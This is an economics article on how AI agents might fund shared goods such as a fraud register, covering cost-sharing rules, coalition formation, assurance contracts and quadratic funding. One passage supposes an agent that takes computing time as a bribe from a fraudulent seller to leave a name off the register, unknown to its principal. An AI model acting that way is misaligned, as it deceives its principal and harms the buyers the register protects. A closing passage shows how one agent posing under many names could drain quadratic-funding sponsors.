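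The method improved results on five kinds of task, though the gains are less clear than they look from the headline figures. On mathematics problems, a group built on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but its average was 43.9%. A single agent that used the same model without the group's restrictions scored 51.9%. On financial research, replacing failed agents mattered more than holding auctions. The full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without replacements.

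Economy of Minds is closer to a team with one owner than to a coalition. All the agents in a group run on the same model, and no agent has a principal who could withdraw it from the group. The groups had only 10 to 17 agents, and people still write the rules, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an account published by the Harvard institute behind the project.

The agents also could not bid dishonestly, because the system sets their bids. It places a newcomer's bid just above its highest rival's, so that the newcomer gets at least one turn, and never changes it. Qi and colleagues prove that agents whose bids exceed what they earn eventually go bankrupt, but colluding agents can survive if the group as a whole makes money from outsiders. They also show that, under certain conditions, the payments reflect what each agent adds in the order in which the agents acted. The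 Shapley value instead averages over all orders. The difference can be large, because agent 2 in the tracing example adds 60, 30 or nothing depending on the order.

### Too many groups to check

The number of possible groups roughly doubles with each added agent. Three agents can form seven groups, counting single agents, while ten can form 1,023 and 20 more than a million. The ten identical agents that share the fraud register don't have to consider every group separately, because only a group's size matters and symmetry gives them equal shares. Agents with different skills or needs would have to find another way to avoid that work.

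One shortcut is to estimate Shapley values from a random sample of groups instead of evaluating every group. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, does this. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared sampled values with exact ones in simulations of four agents over five time steps. With 1,000 samples, the similarity score was typically above 0.99, where 1 means that the estimates are perfectly proportional to the exact values. These simulations were too small to show how well sampling would work for hundreds of agents.

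Another shortcut is to remove each agent once and see how much worse the group does, as *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does for teams of language models. This needs far fewer trials, but as with the formula in Shapley-Coop, the amounts may not add up to what the group earned. It can also undervalue agents that can replace one another. If the second tracer added nothing, removing either tracer would not lower the group's earnings, so both would appear worthless even though the group needs one of them.

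Even a single trial is hard to interpret. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that removing one agent changes the messages that later agents read, so those agents may respond differently for reasons unrelated to the missing work. An agent's contribution also depends on where in the process it acts. They instead trace which statements support each part of the answer in one completed run. In a medical question-answering test with three agents, this method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than evaluating every group, and its ranking of contributions had a correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from the full calculation, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, a language model decides which statement supports which, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single correct answer.

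Mistakes in these estimates affect who should join as well as who gets paid. In a simulation by Eslami, a rule chose from eight agents, adding one only if its estimated contribution exceeded its cost. The rule used about two agents on average and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result. Using all eight achieved only 38.8%, because their work overlapped and each one cost money. When the estimates were noisy, or agents' contributions did not shrink as the group grew, the rule's score fell to as low as 66%. A single owner of all the agents would bear that loss alone, but in a coalition the errors would also leave some principals paying for work that other principals' agents had not done.

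## Why agents stay outside coalitions that produce public goods

Rules for dividing a coalition's earnings matter only to its members. An agent can read the fraud register without joining, so it may do best to skip the talks and let the others pay. The Coase theorem suggests that this free-riding should not be a problem if bargaining is free.

### The Coase theorem

In an old example, smoke from a steel mill dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, gives a numerical version. If the mill runs at a fraction *x* of full output, it earns 1 − (1 − *x*)² and the laundry earns 1 − *x*. Without a deal, the mill runs at full output and earns 1, while the laundry earns nothing. At half output, the mill would earn 0.75 and the laundry 0.5, and their total of 1.25 is the most they can earn together. Since the laundry gains 0.5,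 it can pay the mill more than the 0.25 the mill gives up and still be better off.

Now suppose the law lets the laundry forbid all smoke. Without a bargain, the laundry would earn 1 and the mill nothing, but the mill could offer the laundry more than 0.5 for permission to run at half output. The two bargains lead to the same output, but in this one the mill pays the laundry.

Ronald Coase made this kind of argument in 1960. In the careful version given in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), rational agents that can transact at no cost will allocate resources efficiently however the law first distributes the rights. Dozens of other versions have been published, and some contradict one another. Coase spent about two-thirds of his article on a world where coordination is costly. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) lists the conditions economists now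 usually attach: property rights must be clear and enforced, negotiation must be free, and everyone must know the relevant facts. Agents that hide what a good is worth to them break the last condition, but the problem described here arises even when no agent hides anything.

If the theorem held for the register, the ten agents would agree to produce all of it. Together they would net 140 credits, which they could split equally or in any other way.

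### Choosing whether to bargain

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that if an agreement is voluntary, joining the talks must be voluntary too. They describe a two-stage game. Each agent first decides, without consulting the others, whether to take part. Those that take part then bargain efficiently, as in the Coase theorem, but only among themselves.

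Now suppose the agents can't build the register one batch at a time. Someone has to pay 60 credits for the whole register, which is then worth 20 credits to each of the ten agents. The totals are the same as before, since ten agents sharing the cost would each pay 6 and net 14.

| Members | Cost per member | Each member nets | Each outsider nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
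| 5 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 6 | 14 | (no outsiders) |

Three members would gain nothing by building the register, so we assume that they don't build it and everybody gets 0. Four members would each gain 5 credits by building it. None of them would want to leave, because the other three wouldn't build the register and the leaver would get 0. No outsider would want to join either, because its gain would fall from 20 credits to 8. A coalition of exactly four is therefore an equilibrium, and an efficient one, since the register costs 60 whoever pays. But there are 210 possible groups of four, and every agent would rather be one of the six outside. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody joins, because one agent alone can't afford the register.

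Ten identical agents that decide separately have no way to pick the four that will join. Game theorists often model such cases with a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every agent joins with the same probability, set so that joining and staying out are equally attractive. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, defend this choice by arguing that identical agents would find it hard to coordinate on different roles.

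Joining helps an agent only if exactly three others join, in which case its payoff rises from 0 to 5 credits. If four or more others join, they will build the register anyway, so an agent that joins them only takes on a share of the cost. The expected gain and expected cost are equal when each agent joins with probability 0.186. An agent then has a 15.7% chance of being the needed fourth member, for an expected gain of 0.157 × 5, or about 0.79 credits. It has a 6.8% chance of being unnecessary, and the share it would pay, weighted by that chance, is also about 0.79 credits.

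The ten agents build the register only 9.7% of the time, because at least four of them must join. Each gets 1.4 credits on average, compared with 14 if the register were certain to be built. A larger market lowers that chance. With twenty agents, the same register would be worth 400 credits instead of 200, but each agent would join with probability 0.08, and they would build it only about 6% of the time.

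Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from fully efficient to extremely inefficient in their model, and even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient equilibrium. The register's mixed equilibrium is also fragile. If attending the talks cost each agent 0.2 credits, or 1% of what the register is worth to it, the expected gain from attending would be less than the cost, whatever probability of joining the agents shared. The only symmetric equilibrium left would be for nobody to attend.

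*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played Dixit and Olson's game. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly when they were larger. Letting the players talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate, which suggests that agents may not be able to solve the problem simply by exchanging messages.

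### Why fairer cost shares do not bring everyone in

Economists have designed many cost-sharing rules that lead self-interested participants to provide the efficient amount of a public good. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, point out that these designs assume everyone participates. They examine rules that produce a Lindahl allocation, in which each participant pays a personal price per unit equal to what one more unit is worth to it.

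In one of their examples, agent 1 has 3 units of money and agent 2 has 4. Agent 1 values *y* units of the public good at 2 ln *y* and agent 2 at 3 ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If both participate, agent 1 pays 2 and agent 2 pays 3, which buys 5 units. If agent 1 stays out, agent 2 buys only 3 units. Agent 1 then saves 2 and loses 2 ln 5 − 2 ln 3, or about 1.02, in value from the public good, so it is better off staying out. Agent 2 would also gain by staying out, since it would save 3 and lose about 2.75.

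Saijo and Yamato prove, for two common families of preferences, that cases where everyone would willingly participate become rarer as the group grows and eventually disappear. They assume that an agent that stays out expects all the others to keep participating. If it expected enough of them to leave too, it would participate.

Agents build the original register one batch at a time, at 6 credits a batch. An agent nets 14 credits if all ten contribute and 18 if it alone leaves. If two others leave with it, it nets 14, and if three others do, it nets 12. So it would prefer to stay only if it expected that leaving would cause at least three others to leave too.

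An efficient rule can do worse than no rule if fewer agents participate under it. Wakayama and Yamato compare efficient rules with voluntary giving, in which each participant chooses its own contribution. In an example with two agents, each participates about 95% of the time under an efficient rule and 90% under voluntary giving. As the number of agents grows, participation becomes higher under voluntary giving. When there are many agents and the public good is valuable enough, voluntary giving can produce more of the good and leave the agents better off.

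### Predicting what the others will do

So far the agents have decided simultaneously. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, let them form coalitions one after another, so an agent considering staying out can predict how the rest will respond. In Dixit and Olson's all-or-nothing case, deciding in sequence solves the coordination problem. The early movers stay out because they know the last few agents will form a coalition just large enough to build the good. In the register example, six agents would stay out and the last four would pay.

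Ray and Vohra mainly study public goods that can be provided in varying amounts. They write about regions that control pollution, but the same calculation applies to agents checking complaints if each batch is worth 1 credit to every agent and checking *z* batches costs an agent ½*z*² credits. The cost rises faster than the number of batches, perhaps because agents check the easy cases first.

An agent on its own considers only its own benefit. It chooses *z*, the number of batches it checks, to maximise *z* − ½*z*², which gives *z* = 1. A coalition of *s* agents counts the benefit to all its members, so each member maximises *sz* − ½*z*² and checks *s* batches. Together the members check *s*² batches, and the work reduces each member's payoff by ½*s*². An agent's payoff is therefore the total number of batches that all the coalitions check, minus half the square of its own coalition's size.

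Two agents each net 2 − ½ = 1.5 if they work alone and 4 − 2 = 2 if they join forces, so they join. With three agents, one that stays out knows the other two will join forces and check 4 batches. It nets 1 + 4 − ½ = 4.5. All three together would check 9 batches and net 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 each. Ray and Vohra assume agents choose the larger coalition in a tie, so all three join.

With four agents, one can stay out and expect the other three to stay in a coalition, as they would if they were the only three agents. The one outside nets 1 + 9 − ½ = 9.5, more than the 16 − 8 = 8 it would net in a coalition of four. So one agent stays out, and the other three net 5.5 each.

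Adding a fifth agent changes the prediction back to full cooperation, because each agent knows that if it left, one of the remaining four would leave too. The first agent to leave would then net 1 + 1 + 9 − ½ = 10.5. Two agents that left as a pair would net slightly more, 11 each, but all five net 12.5 each if they stay together.

| Agents | Best way to stay out | Payoff from staying out | Payoff if all join |
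|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One alone, leaving 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | One alone, leaving 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | One alone, leaving 3 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 5 | A pair, leaving 3 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 8 | A group of 3, leaving 5 | 29.5 | 32 |
| 10 | A pair, leaving 8 | 66 | 50 |

All the agents cooperate again when there are eight of them, then 13, then 20. For any other number, the agents form the largest group they can whose size is one of these cooperative numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and so on), and the remaining agents split by the same rule. Ten agents therefore split into groups of eight and two. The eight net 36 credits each and the two net 66 each, for a total of 420 out of a possible 500. One agent leaving alone would get 65.5, because the nine it left behind would split into eight and one.

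The exact sequence depends on the agents being identical and on one particular cost formula, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. Ray and Vohra's bounds are more general. With quadratic costs, the agents always keep more than a third of the greatest possible gain, however many there are. This is because if staying out did too much damage, somebody would propose a coalition of everyone and the rest would accept for fear of the alternative. For *n* agents, the number of coalitions *k* satisfies 2^(*k*−1) < *n*, whether or not costs are quadratic, so 100 agents form at most seven coalitions and 1,000 form at most ten.

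These results are much milder than Dixit and Olson's, partly because Ray and Vohra's agents act in sequence and can see which coalitions have already formed. Ten agents deciding at the same time wouldn't have that information.

### Minimum participation rules

An obvious solution is to require a minimum number of members. If the agents agree that nobody contributes unless all ten join, an agent that stays out gets 0 instead of 18, and one that joins gets 14. Treaties often contain such minimum participation rules. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55% of 1990 greenhouse gas emissions, and a convention to protect the north-east Atlantic needed all 13 of its parties. An assurance contract applies the same principle to money by collecting each pledge only if enough others pledge too.

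In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), players vote on the minimum coalition size before deciding whether to join, when nobody knows who will end up in the coalition. In the batch-by-batch register, *s* contributors net 2*s* − 6 credits each and outsiders net 2*s*. An agent with an *s*/10 chance of being a contributor therefore expects 1.4*s* credits. That is 5.6 with a minimum of four and 14 with a minimum of ten, so self-interested agents would vote for ten and then join.

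In the laboratory, this worked well when an efficient coalition had to include everyone. Coalitions formed most of the time, and most of them were efficient. When half the group was enough, the efficient coalition formed in only 23% of trials, and in 18% everyone joined even though this brought no gain. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to inequality aversion, a dislike of earning more or less than others.

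In the all-or-nothing register, each member of a coalition of four nets 5 credits, while each of the six outsiders nets 20. The formula averages the six 15-credit gaps over the nine other agents, which gives 10. It then multiplies 10 by a weight for how much the member dislikes being behind, and subtracts the result from the member's 5 credits. If the weight is above 0.5, the member feels worse off than with no register, so it will block the register and give up the 5 credits. An AI agent that counted only its principal's credits would accept, but an agent trained to insist on fair treatment might not.

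The other weakness of a minimum is that the members may not stick to it. If nine agents join when the rule requires ten, each nets 12 if they go ahead anyway and 0 if they give up. The tenth agent can foresee this and stay out to collect its 18. Ray and Vohra argue that a plan is not credible if the remaining agents contribute nothing just because somebody left.

People carry out such threats more often than this reasoning implies. Okada cites a four-player experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which players were reluctant to form a coalition when somebody had stayed out, and about 75% of successful coalitions included all four players. *The Effect of Voluntary Participation on Cooperation* (2017) reports that the threat of non-participation was a powerful way to discipline free riders in a one-round public goods experiment. But minimums don't make every design work. *On the Formation of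 Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) found that few players joined when members had to take full account of one another's benefits, as the theory predicts.

### Renegotiation and walking away

If nine of the ten agents in the batch-by-batch register have agreed to contribute, they net 12 credits each and the outsider nets 18, for a total of 126. If the outsider also contributed, the total would be 140. The nine could offer to split the extra 14 credits equally among all ten, which would give the latecomer 19.4 and the others 13.4 each. Everyone would gain, so why would the talks stop at nine?

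Okada argues that agents need not stay outside such coalitions. In Okada's model, agents that have stayed out can join in any later round, and those already inside keep their current agreement until everybody accepts a new one. If the chance that talks end after any given round is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which all the agents join at once. Identical agents with equal chances of making proposals would then share the gains equally. The later *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022), also by Okada, shows that for any chance of the talks ending, all the agents join within a finite number of rounds unless the talks end first. This result applies to equilibria in which agents don't choose randomly and their choices depend only on the current state of the talks.

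Ray and Vohra accept that renegotiation can eventually produce an efficient outcome, but they doubt that it can do so from the start. In their four-agent case, the three members could offer the outsider 14 to join, which would leave them 6 each instead of 5.5. But the outsider can get 14 only if it first commits to staying out, so it would refuse an earlier offer of an equal split, which would give it only 8. Until the outsider joins, the group loses what that agent would have produced, and it may never recover the loss if the commitment is hard to reverse.

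Ellingsen and Paltseva extend the objection to goods that outsiders cannot use for free. Two families live on an island and want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good one, each family gains 8. If family A instead refuses to take part and waits to buy access later, the two families will split the value of its access equally. Family B would then net 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one and family A nets 10. Family A gains 2 by refusing, but the families' combined gain falls from 16 to 15. A register that locked out agents that hadn't paid could have the same problem if its members later sold them access.

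Extra rounds of bargaining would solve this if an agent could refuse for only one round at a time. Ellingsen and Paltseva show that the outcome is then fully efficient, provided there are enough rounds and joining is irreversible. They reject the assumption that refusals last only one round, because it forces reluctant parties to keep returning to the talks. If agents can instead stay away until the deadline, they leave immediately, and extra rounds change nothing. An agent that stays in the talks and waits risks being the last one the founder signs up, on worse terms than it would have had outside the coalition.

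In one model with many agents, a club that forms by recruiting agents never has more than two members. Each recruit improves the good the club produces, which makes staying out more attractive to the next agent and recruiting that agent more expensive. The good can still be close to the ideal quality if outsiders have little bargaining power over access.

Whether renegotiation works therefore depends largely on whether an agent can commit to its refusal. A party that leaves can also do less harm if it makes a binding promise to contribute. Suppose family A leaves but promises to pay 1.5 towards a good cable. Family B would then net 5.5 from the good cable and 5 from the poor one, so it would buy the good one. Family A would net 12 − 1.5 = 10.5, more than it got without the promise. Ellingsen and Paltseva leave open whether such promises would always lead to an efficient result.

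### Who owns the decision to stay out

In a later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that two parties who can sign contracts about their actions reach an efficient outcome whether or not participation is compulsory. The island families fail because they can negotiate again after one of them has bought the cable. When there are more than two parties and participation is voluntary, in some situations every equilibrium that meets their consistency test is inefficient, and public goods are the main case.

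Their remedy is to change who has the right to take which actions. If individuals can't act however they please, they can't profit by avoiding an agreement and acting alone. Where an action requires an asset, this may mean that the group should own the asset. Dixit and Olson likewise outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency.

A marketplace that controls who may trade could require every buying agent to pay 6 credits towards the register's fraud checks. All ten would pay, and each would net 14 credits. But buyers could move to a marketplace without the fee and still read the register, and a marketplace that earns commission on fraudulent sales might not want to charge a fee that funds checks to expose them.

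### What changes with AI agents

AI agents make some of the theorem's conditions more realistic because they can exchange thousands of offers for less than a human negotiator charges for one meeting. This could matter when attendance costs keep agents away, since no agents attended the register talks when the fee was 0.2 credits. But even when the talks were free, agents built the register only one time in ten, so cheap bargaining can't be the whole solution.

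Negotiating quickly helps agents form a coalition if they can reconsider a refusal. Battaglini and Palfrey observe that fund drives stay open for weeks or months because time helps people coordinate. Fast agents could fit many rounds of talks into a few seconds, leaving less time for an interruption before everyone has joined. But if refusals are final, fast agents would have a strong reason to race to refuse first. In Ray and Vohra's four-agent case, the first agent to commit to staying out gets 9.5 and the others get 5.5 each.

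The symmetric mixed equilibrium is more plausible for copied agents than for people, because ten copies of one model with the same instructions are almost identical, and nothing in their reasoning would tell them which four should pay. They could choose the four by public lottery. An agent drawn as one of the four would want to join, since refusing would destroy the register and cost it 5 credits. Before the draw, each would expect 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 credits. However, an agent that opted out of the lottery would get 20 as long as at least four others stayed in, so the agents would face the same choice when deciding whether to enter the lottery.

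Copies might also reason that they will all make the same decision. An agent that believed this would join, because it would expect 14 credits if all joined and nothing if all refused. Under standard game theory, this argument fails because one agent's choice doesn't cause another's. The experiments with language models give the argument little support, since groups consisting only of o1 free rode heavily in Li and Shirado's games. Even if copies did cooperate for this reason, a principal could gain by replacing its copy with a different agent that stayed out.

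The ability to commit to staying out may matter most. A person who walks out of a negotiation can return later, and the others know it. But a principal could give its agent a fixed instruction never to pay for shared goods and let the other agents inspect that instruction. If they believed that nobody would change it, they would have to plan without that agent. They could wait for a change if the principal could easily make one. An agent that needs its user's approval to pay has a weaker version of the same advantage, since it can truthfully tell the others that it has no authority to agree.

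Technology that lets an agent credibly refuse to join could also make its promise to pay credible. An agent that leaves the talks could make a binding offer to pay, say, 2 credits if the others build the register, as family A did with the cable. In the all-or-nothing case, the other three agents, who would otherwise break even, could then build the register and net two-thirds of a credit each, while the agent that left would net 18.

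## Paying agents to contribute

An agent has more reason to contribute if it gets something in return that free riders don't. Mancur Olson called such private rewards selective incentives in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A trade union, for example, wins higher wages for everyone in the factory but offers cheap insurance only to workers who pay their dues.

In the batch-by-batch register, an agent loses 4 credits by contributing, so a private reward of more than 4 would make contributing its dominant strategy. With a reward of 5, an agent nets 19 credits if it contributes and 18 if it doesn't, assuming the other nine contribute. Rewarding all ten costs 50 credits, much less than the 140 they gain from the register. But someone has to fund the rewards, and each agent would again prefer that the others do it. The marketplace might pay, because buyers who lose less to fraud can spend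 more there.

The coalition could also reward contributors in kind, for instance by sending them new entries a day before everyone else. This costs almost nothing, but it makes the register less useful to the other buyers, who would learn about a fraudulent seller a day late.

### Who receives the payment

When a marketplace pays an AI agent 5 credits, the money normally goes to the principal's account. The reward then works only if the agent counts that money when it decides whether to contribute. An agent with instructions to minimise spending on shared services might refuse to pay 6 credits for a reward of 10, because it counts only what it spends. The money doesn't have to be real, and the $1,000 bonus that almost tripled o3's output in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues was imaginary. It presumably worked because the agents had instructions to maximise revenue.

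The coalition could instead pay the agent in something it uses, such as computing time. If the agent has unfinished work, this is another way of paying the principal, who gets more done. It would reward the agent itself only if the agent wanted computing time for its own sake, and Hadfield and Koh's doubts about whether language models have stable preferences apply to that preference too.

An agent that did want computing time would also be easier to bribe. A fraudulent seller could offer it some in return for leaving a name off the register, as a supplier might offer a purchasing manager a kickback, and the principal might never find out. Principals therefore have good reason to require that all payments go to them. The pledges and bonuses described below go to the principals, and the agents count every credit.

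### Pledges that depend on other pledges

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) distinguishes two reasons for not contributing: free riding, and the fear of paying towards something that fails because too few others pay. In one example, a town needs a dike six feet high to hold back a river. If the dike is too low, each person who helped build it loses 100. If it is high enough, each helper gains 900 and each neighbour who didn't help gains 950.

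An assurance contract removes the fear of wasted effort. The mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up, so nobody can lose the 100. But the idle neighbour still does better than the helpers. If work starts only when everyone turns up, nobody gains by free riding. However, everyone staying at home is still an equilibrium, because one person turning up alone would not start the work.

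The same happens with the all-or-nothing register, which costs 60 credits and is worth 20 to each of the ten agents. Suppose each agent can pledge 6 credits, and an organiser collects the pledges only if all ten agents pledge. An agent that expects another agent to refuse gains nothing by pledging, so even a tiny cost of pledging would deter it. If every agent expects a refusal, none of them pledges and the register goes unfunded.

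Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a refund bonus, which the organiser pays to everyone who pledged if the campaign misses its target. Suppose the bonus is 1 credit. The table shows what an agent nets when all ten pledges are needed, and what it would net if the register cost only 48 credits, so that eight pledges were enough.

| Other agents that pledge | Ten needed: pledge | Ten needed: refuse | Eight needed: pledge | Eight needed: refuse |
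|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| 9 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 20 |

When all ten must pledge, pledging is better in every row, so it is a dominant strategy. All ten pledge, and the organiser never pays the bonus.

The organiser could exploit this by charging 19 credits instead of 6. Each agent would still net 1 by pledging, and the organiser would keep 130 of the 140 credits that the register creates. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards cost.

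Like a minimum participation rule, the contract works only if no second campaign follows a failed one. If one agent refused and the organiser then offered the other nine a new contract at 6.67 credits each, they would gain by accepting, and the one that refused would net 20 credits. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the pledges and apply the target automatically, as *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes. However, it can't stop the nine from signing a second contract.

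### When fewer pledges are enough

If eight pledges are enough, pledging is no longer dominant, because an agent that expects eight or nine others to pledge nets 20 credits by refusing and only 14 by pledging. The bonus still rules out the equilibrium in which nobody pledges, since any agent could then gain 1 credit by pledging. In every equilibrium where agents don't choose at random, exactly eight agents pledge and the register goes ahead. But there are 45 possible groups of eight, and each agent would rather be one of the two left out.

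The bonus can also help agents that have no way of choosing who pays. Ten identical agents that decided separately built the 60-credit register only 9.7% of the time, although any four of them could have shared the cost. If an organiser promises 1 credit to each agent that joins when fewer than four do, each agent's probability of joining rises from 0.186 to 0.244, and the agents build the register 21% of the time, which is still only about one time in five. Each agent's expected gain rises from 1.4 credits to 3.1, while the organiser expects to pay 1.5 credits in total.

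If the organiser can exclude agents that don't pledge, refusing gains them nothing, so pledging is the dominant strategy whatever the target. This doesn't work for an open register, which agents can use without pledging.

Agents that value the good differently cause more trouble. Suppose the full register is worth only 5 credits to an agent that seldom trades. If the agent pledges 6, it loses 1 credit when the campaign succeeds and gains 1 when the campaign fails, so it will pledge if it thinks failure is more likely. Such pledges can accidentally push a campaign over its target. In a talk summarised in the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok described a related problem of "force riders", who sign up for the bonus and so make others pay for goods they didn't want.

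Tabarrok's 1998 paper also covers the case where only the agents know what the good is worth to them. In one example, their values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the good costs nothing to produce, so producing it is always worthwhile. A profit-maximising organiser would set the target at about half the group and reach it only about half the time. In a large group, the bonus would also have to be about as large as the price. A small bonus is enough only when the organiser knows roughly what each agent would pay.

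### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested the idea on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, and only that student knew the amount. Students could give as often as they liked, and everyone saw each contribution as it arrived. If the group reached 300, each student received what the project was worth to them, even if they had given nothing. If not, contributors got their money back.

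Some campaigns offered no bonus. Others promised contributors an extra 20% of what they had given if the campaign failed, either on all contributions or only on those made in the first minute. To judge whether bonuses pay for themselves, the researchers calculated what a fundraiser would earn if the project cost $273 of the $300.

| Bonus | Campaigns that succeeded | Average bonuses per campaign | Fundraiser's average earnings |
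|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 0 | 15.4 |
| 20%, at any time | 60.5% | 21.4 | 3.1 |
| 20%, first minute only | 67.0% | 12.8 | 16.4 |

The early bonus raised the success rate by just over half. Bonuses fell due whenever a campaign failed, which happened 33% of the time with the early bonus and 39.5% of the time with the bonus that applied at any time, although in theory the organiser of a worthwhile project never pays one. The bonus that applied at any time was so expensive that the fundraiser would have done better without it. The early bonus roughly paid for itself, more clearly so if the fundraiser kept a larger margin.

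The two bonuses differed mainly in how early people gave. At some point in most campaigns, the remaining gap became small enough that one person could profitably fill it alone. Campaigns typically reached this point after 58 seconds with the early bonus, but after 110 seconds with the bonus that applied at any time, which left ten seconds to settle who would pay. Success rates fell over the session as more people held back until the end. AI agents could hold back until the last few milliseconds, so setting the bonus deadline well before the pledge deadline might matter even more for them.

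Every project in the experiment was worth much more to the group than it cost, so the experiment couldn't show whether bonuses would also fund projects that cost more than they were worth.

A newer experiment by the same three economists more closely resembles the register in which any four agents can pay. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, gives the results. Participants owned assets that a buyer wanted to combine, and the purchase went through only if enough of them agreed to sell. Owners who held out could earn more than those who sold, just as the agents outside a coalition of four do better than its members. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often groups reached the threshold.

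Offering a bonus can also signal a project's quality to contributors. In *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), 168 students played inventors and investors. Inventors knew whether their invention was good, while investors were only occasionally warned about bad ones. An invention went ahead only if two investors each put in $1. If just one did, that investor got the dollar back, plus another from the inventor if the inventor had offered a bonus. Bad inventions were more likely to fall short of two investors, so offering a bonus on them was riskier.

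Inventors offered bonuses on 70% of good inventions and 31% of bad ones, and investors responded to the difference. Good inventions received funding 45.9% of the time when inventors chose whether to offer a bonus, compared with 17.5% when bonuses were assigned at random. Bad inventions received funding about 13% of the time in both cases.

Language models don't always draw the same inference. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) repeated this experiment with models in both roles. With the original instructions, GPT-4o reversed the human result. Its inventors treated the bonus as a cost and rarely offered it, and its investors treated it as extra money rather than as evidence about the invention. GPT-4o matched the human result only after the researchers told it to calculate the probabilities step by step.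 GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only an overview of the experiment's design.

This weakness matters less for the register. An agent deciding whether to pledge 6 credits only has to see that the bonus is worth having, which GPT-4o's investors did. It would matter if several organisers proposed registers of different quality and the agents had to pick one.

In August 2026, Tabarrok summarized the case for refund bonuses in an explainer, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*. Paul Samuelson, who gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954, doubted that markets could supply them, because people gain by understating what a good is worth to them. The explainer presents refund bonuses as a challenge to that view. But the 1998 paper treated understated values and unwillingness to pay as separate problems and focused on the second. The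 experiments also mainly test whether people pay, so they don't fully answer Samuelson's objection.

Organisers have used bonuses only sporadically outside the laboratory. *Signaling Quality* mentions EnsureDone, a crowdfunding site, and Próspera, a private city in Honduras that has used bonuses to fund local public goods. One obstacle is that organisers have to risk money on bonuses before they have earned anything.

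### Quadratic funding

A refund bonus is useful when the organiser already knows which good to fund and what it costs. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed, lets the contributors' gifts decide how much each project receives. The rule adds up the square roots of the gifts to a project and squares the total:

Funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Ten gifts of 1 credit produce (10 × 1)² = 100 credits, while a single gift of 10 produces only 10. A sponsor has to add the 90 credits that the ten gifts don't cover. According to *TwoStepDemocracy*, Gitcoin Grants uses this method to fund shared software for blockchains.

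Each gift is worth more when others give too. If nine agents have each given 1 credit to the register, the project receives 81. A tenth agent's gift of 1 credit raises this to 100, which adds 19 credits of checking. In the batch-by-batch register, 6 credits of checking save each agent 2 credits, so those 19 save the giver about 6.3. Without the sponsor, the same gift would have saved the giver a third of a credit.

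The formula is designed to give the project the efficient amount of funding under ideal conditions. When an agent that has given *c* gives slightly more, funding rises by *S*/√*c* for each extra credit, where *S* is the sum of the square roots of all the contributions. If one more credit of funding is worth *v* to the agent, it keeps giving until *v* × *S*/√*c* = 1, or √*c* = *vS*. Adding this up over all the agents gives *S* on the left and *S* times the sum of their *v*'s on the right, so the *v*'s must add up to 1. The last credit of funding is then worth exactly 1 credit to the group as a whole. This assumes that the agents ignore where the sponsor's money comes from.

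However, quadratic funding doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, in which nobody gives. If only one agent gives 1 credit, the sponsor adds nothing and the agent loses two thirds of a credit.

A more serious problem is that the sponsor's contribution depends on the number of givers, and one agent can pretend to be several. If an agent gives 1 credit under each of ten names, the sponsor adds 90, just as it would for ten separate agents. An agent that owned the project could keep the 90. In general, splitting a gift equally among *m* names multiplies the funding by *m*.

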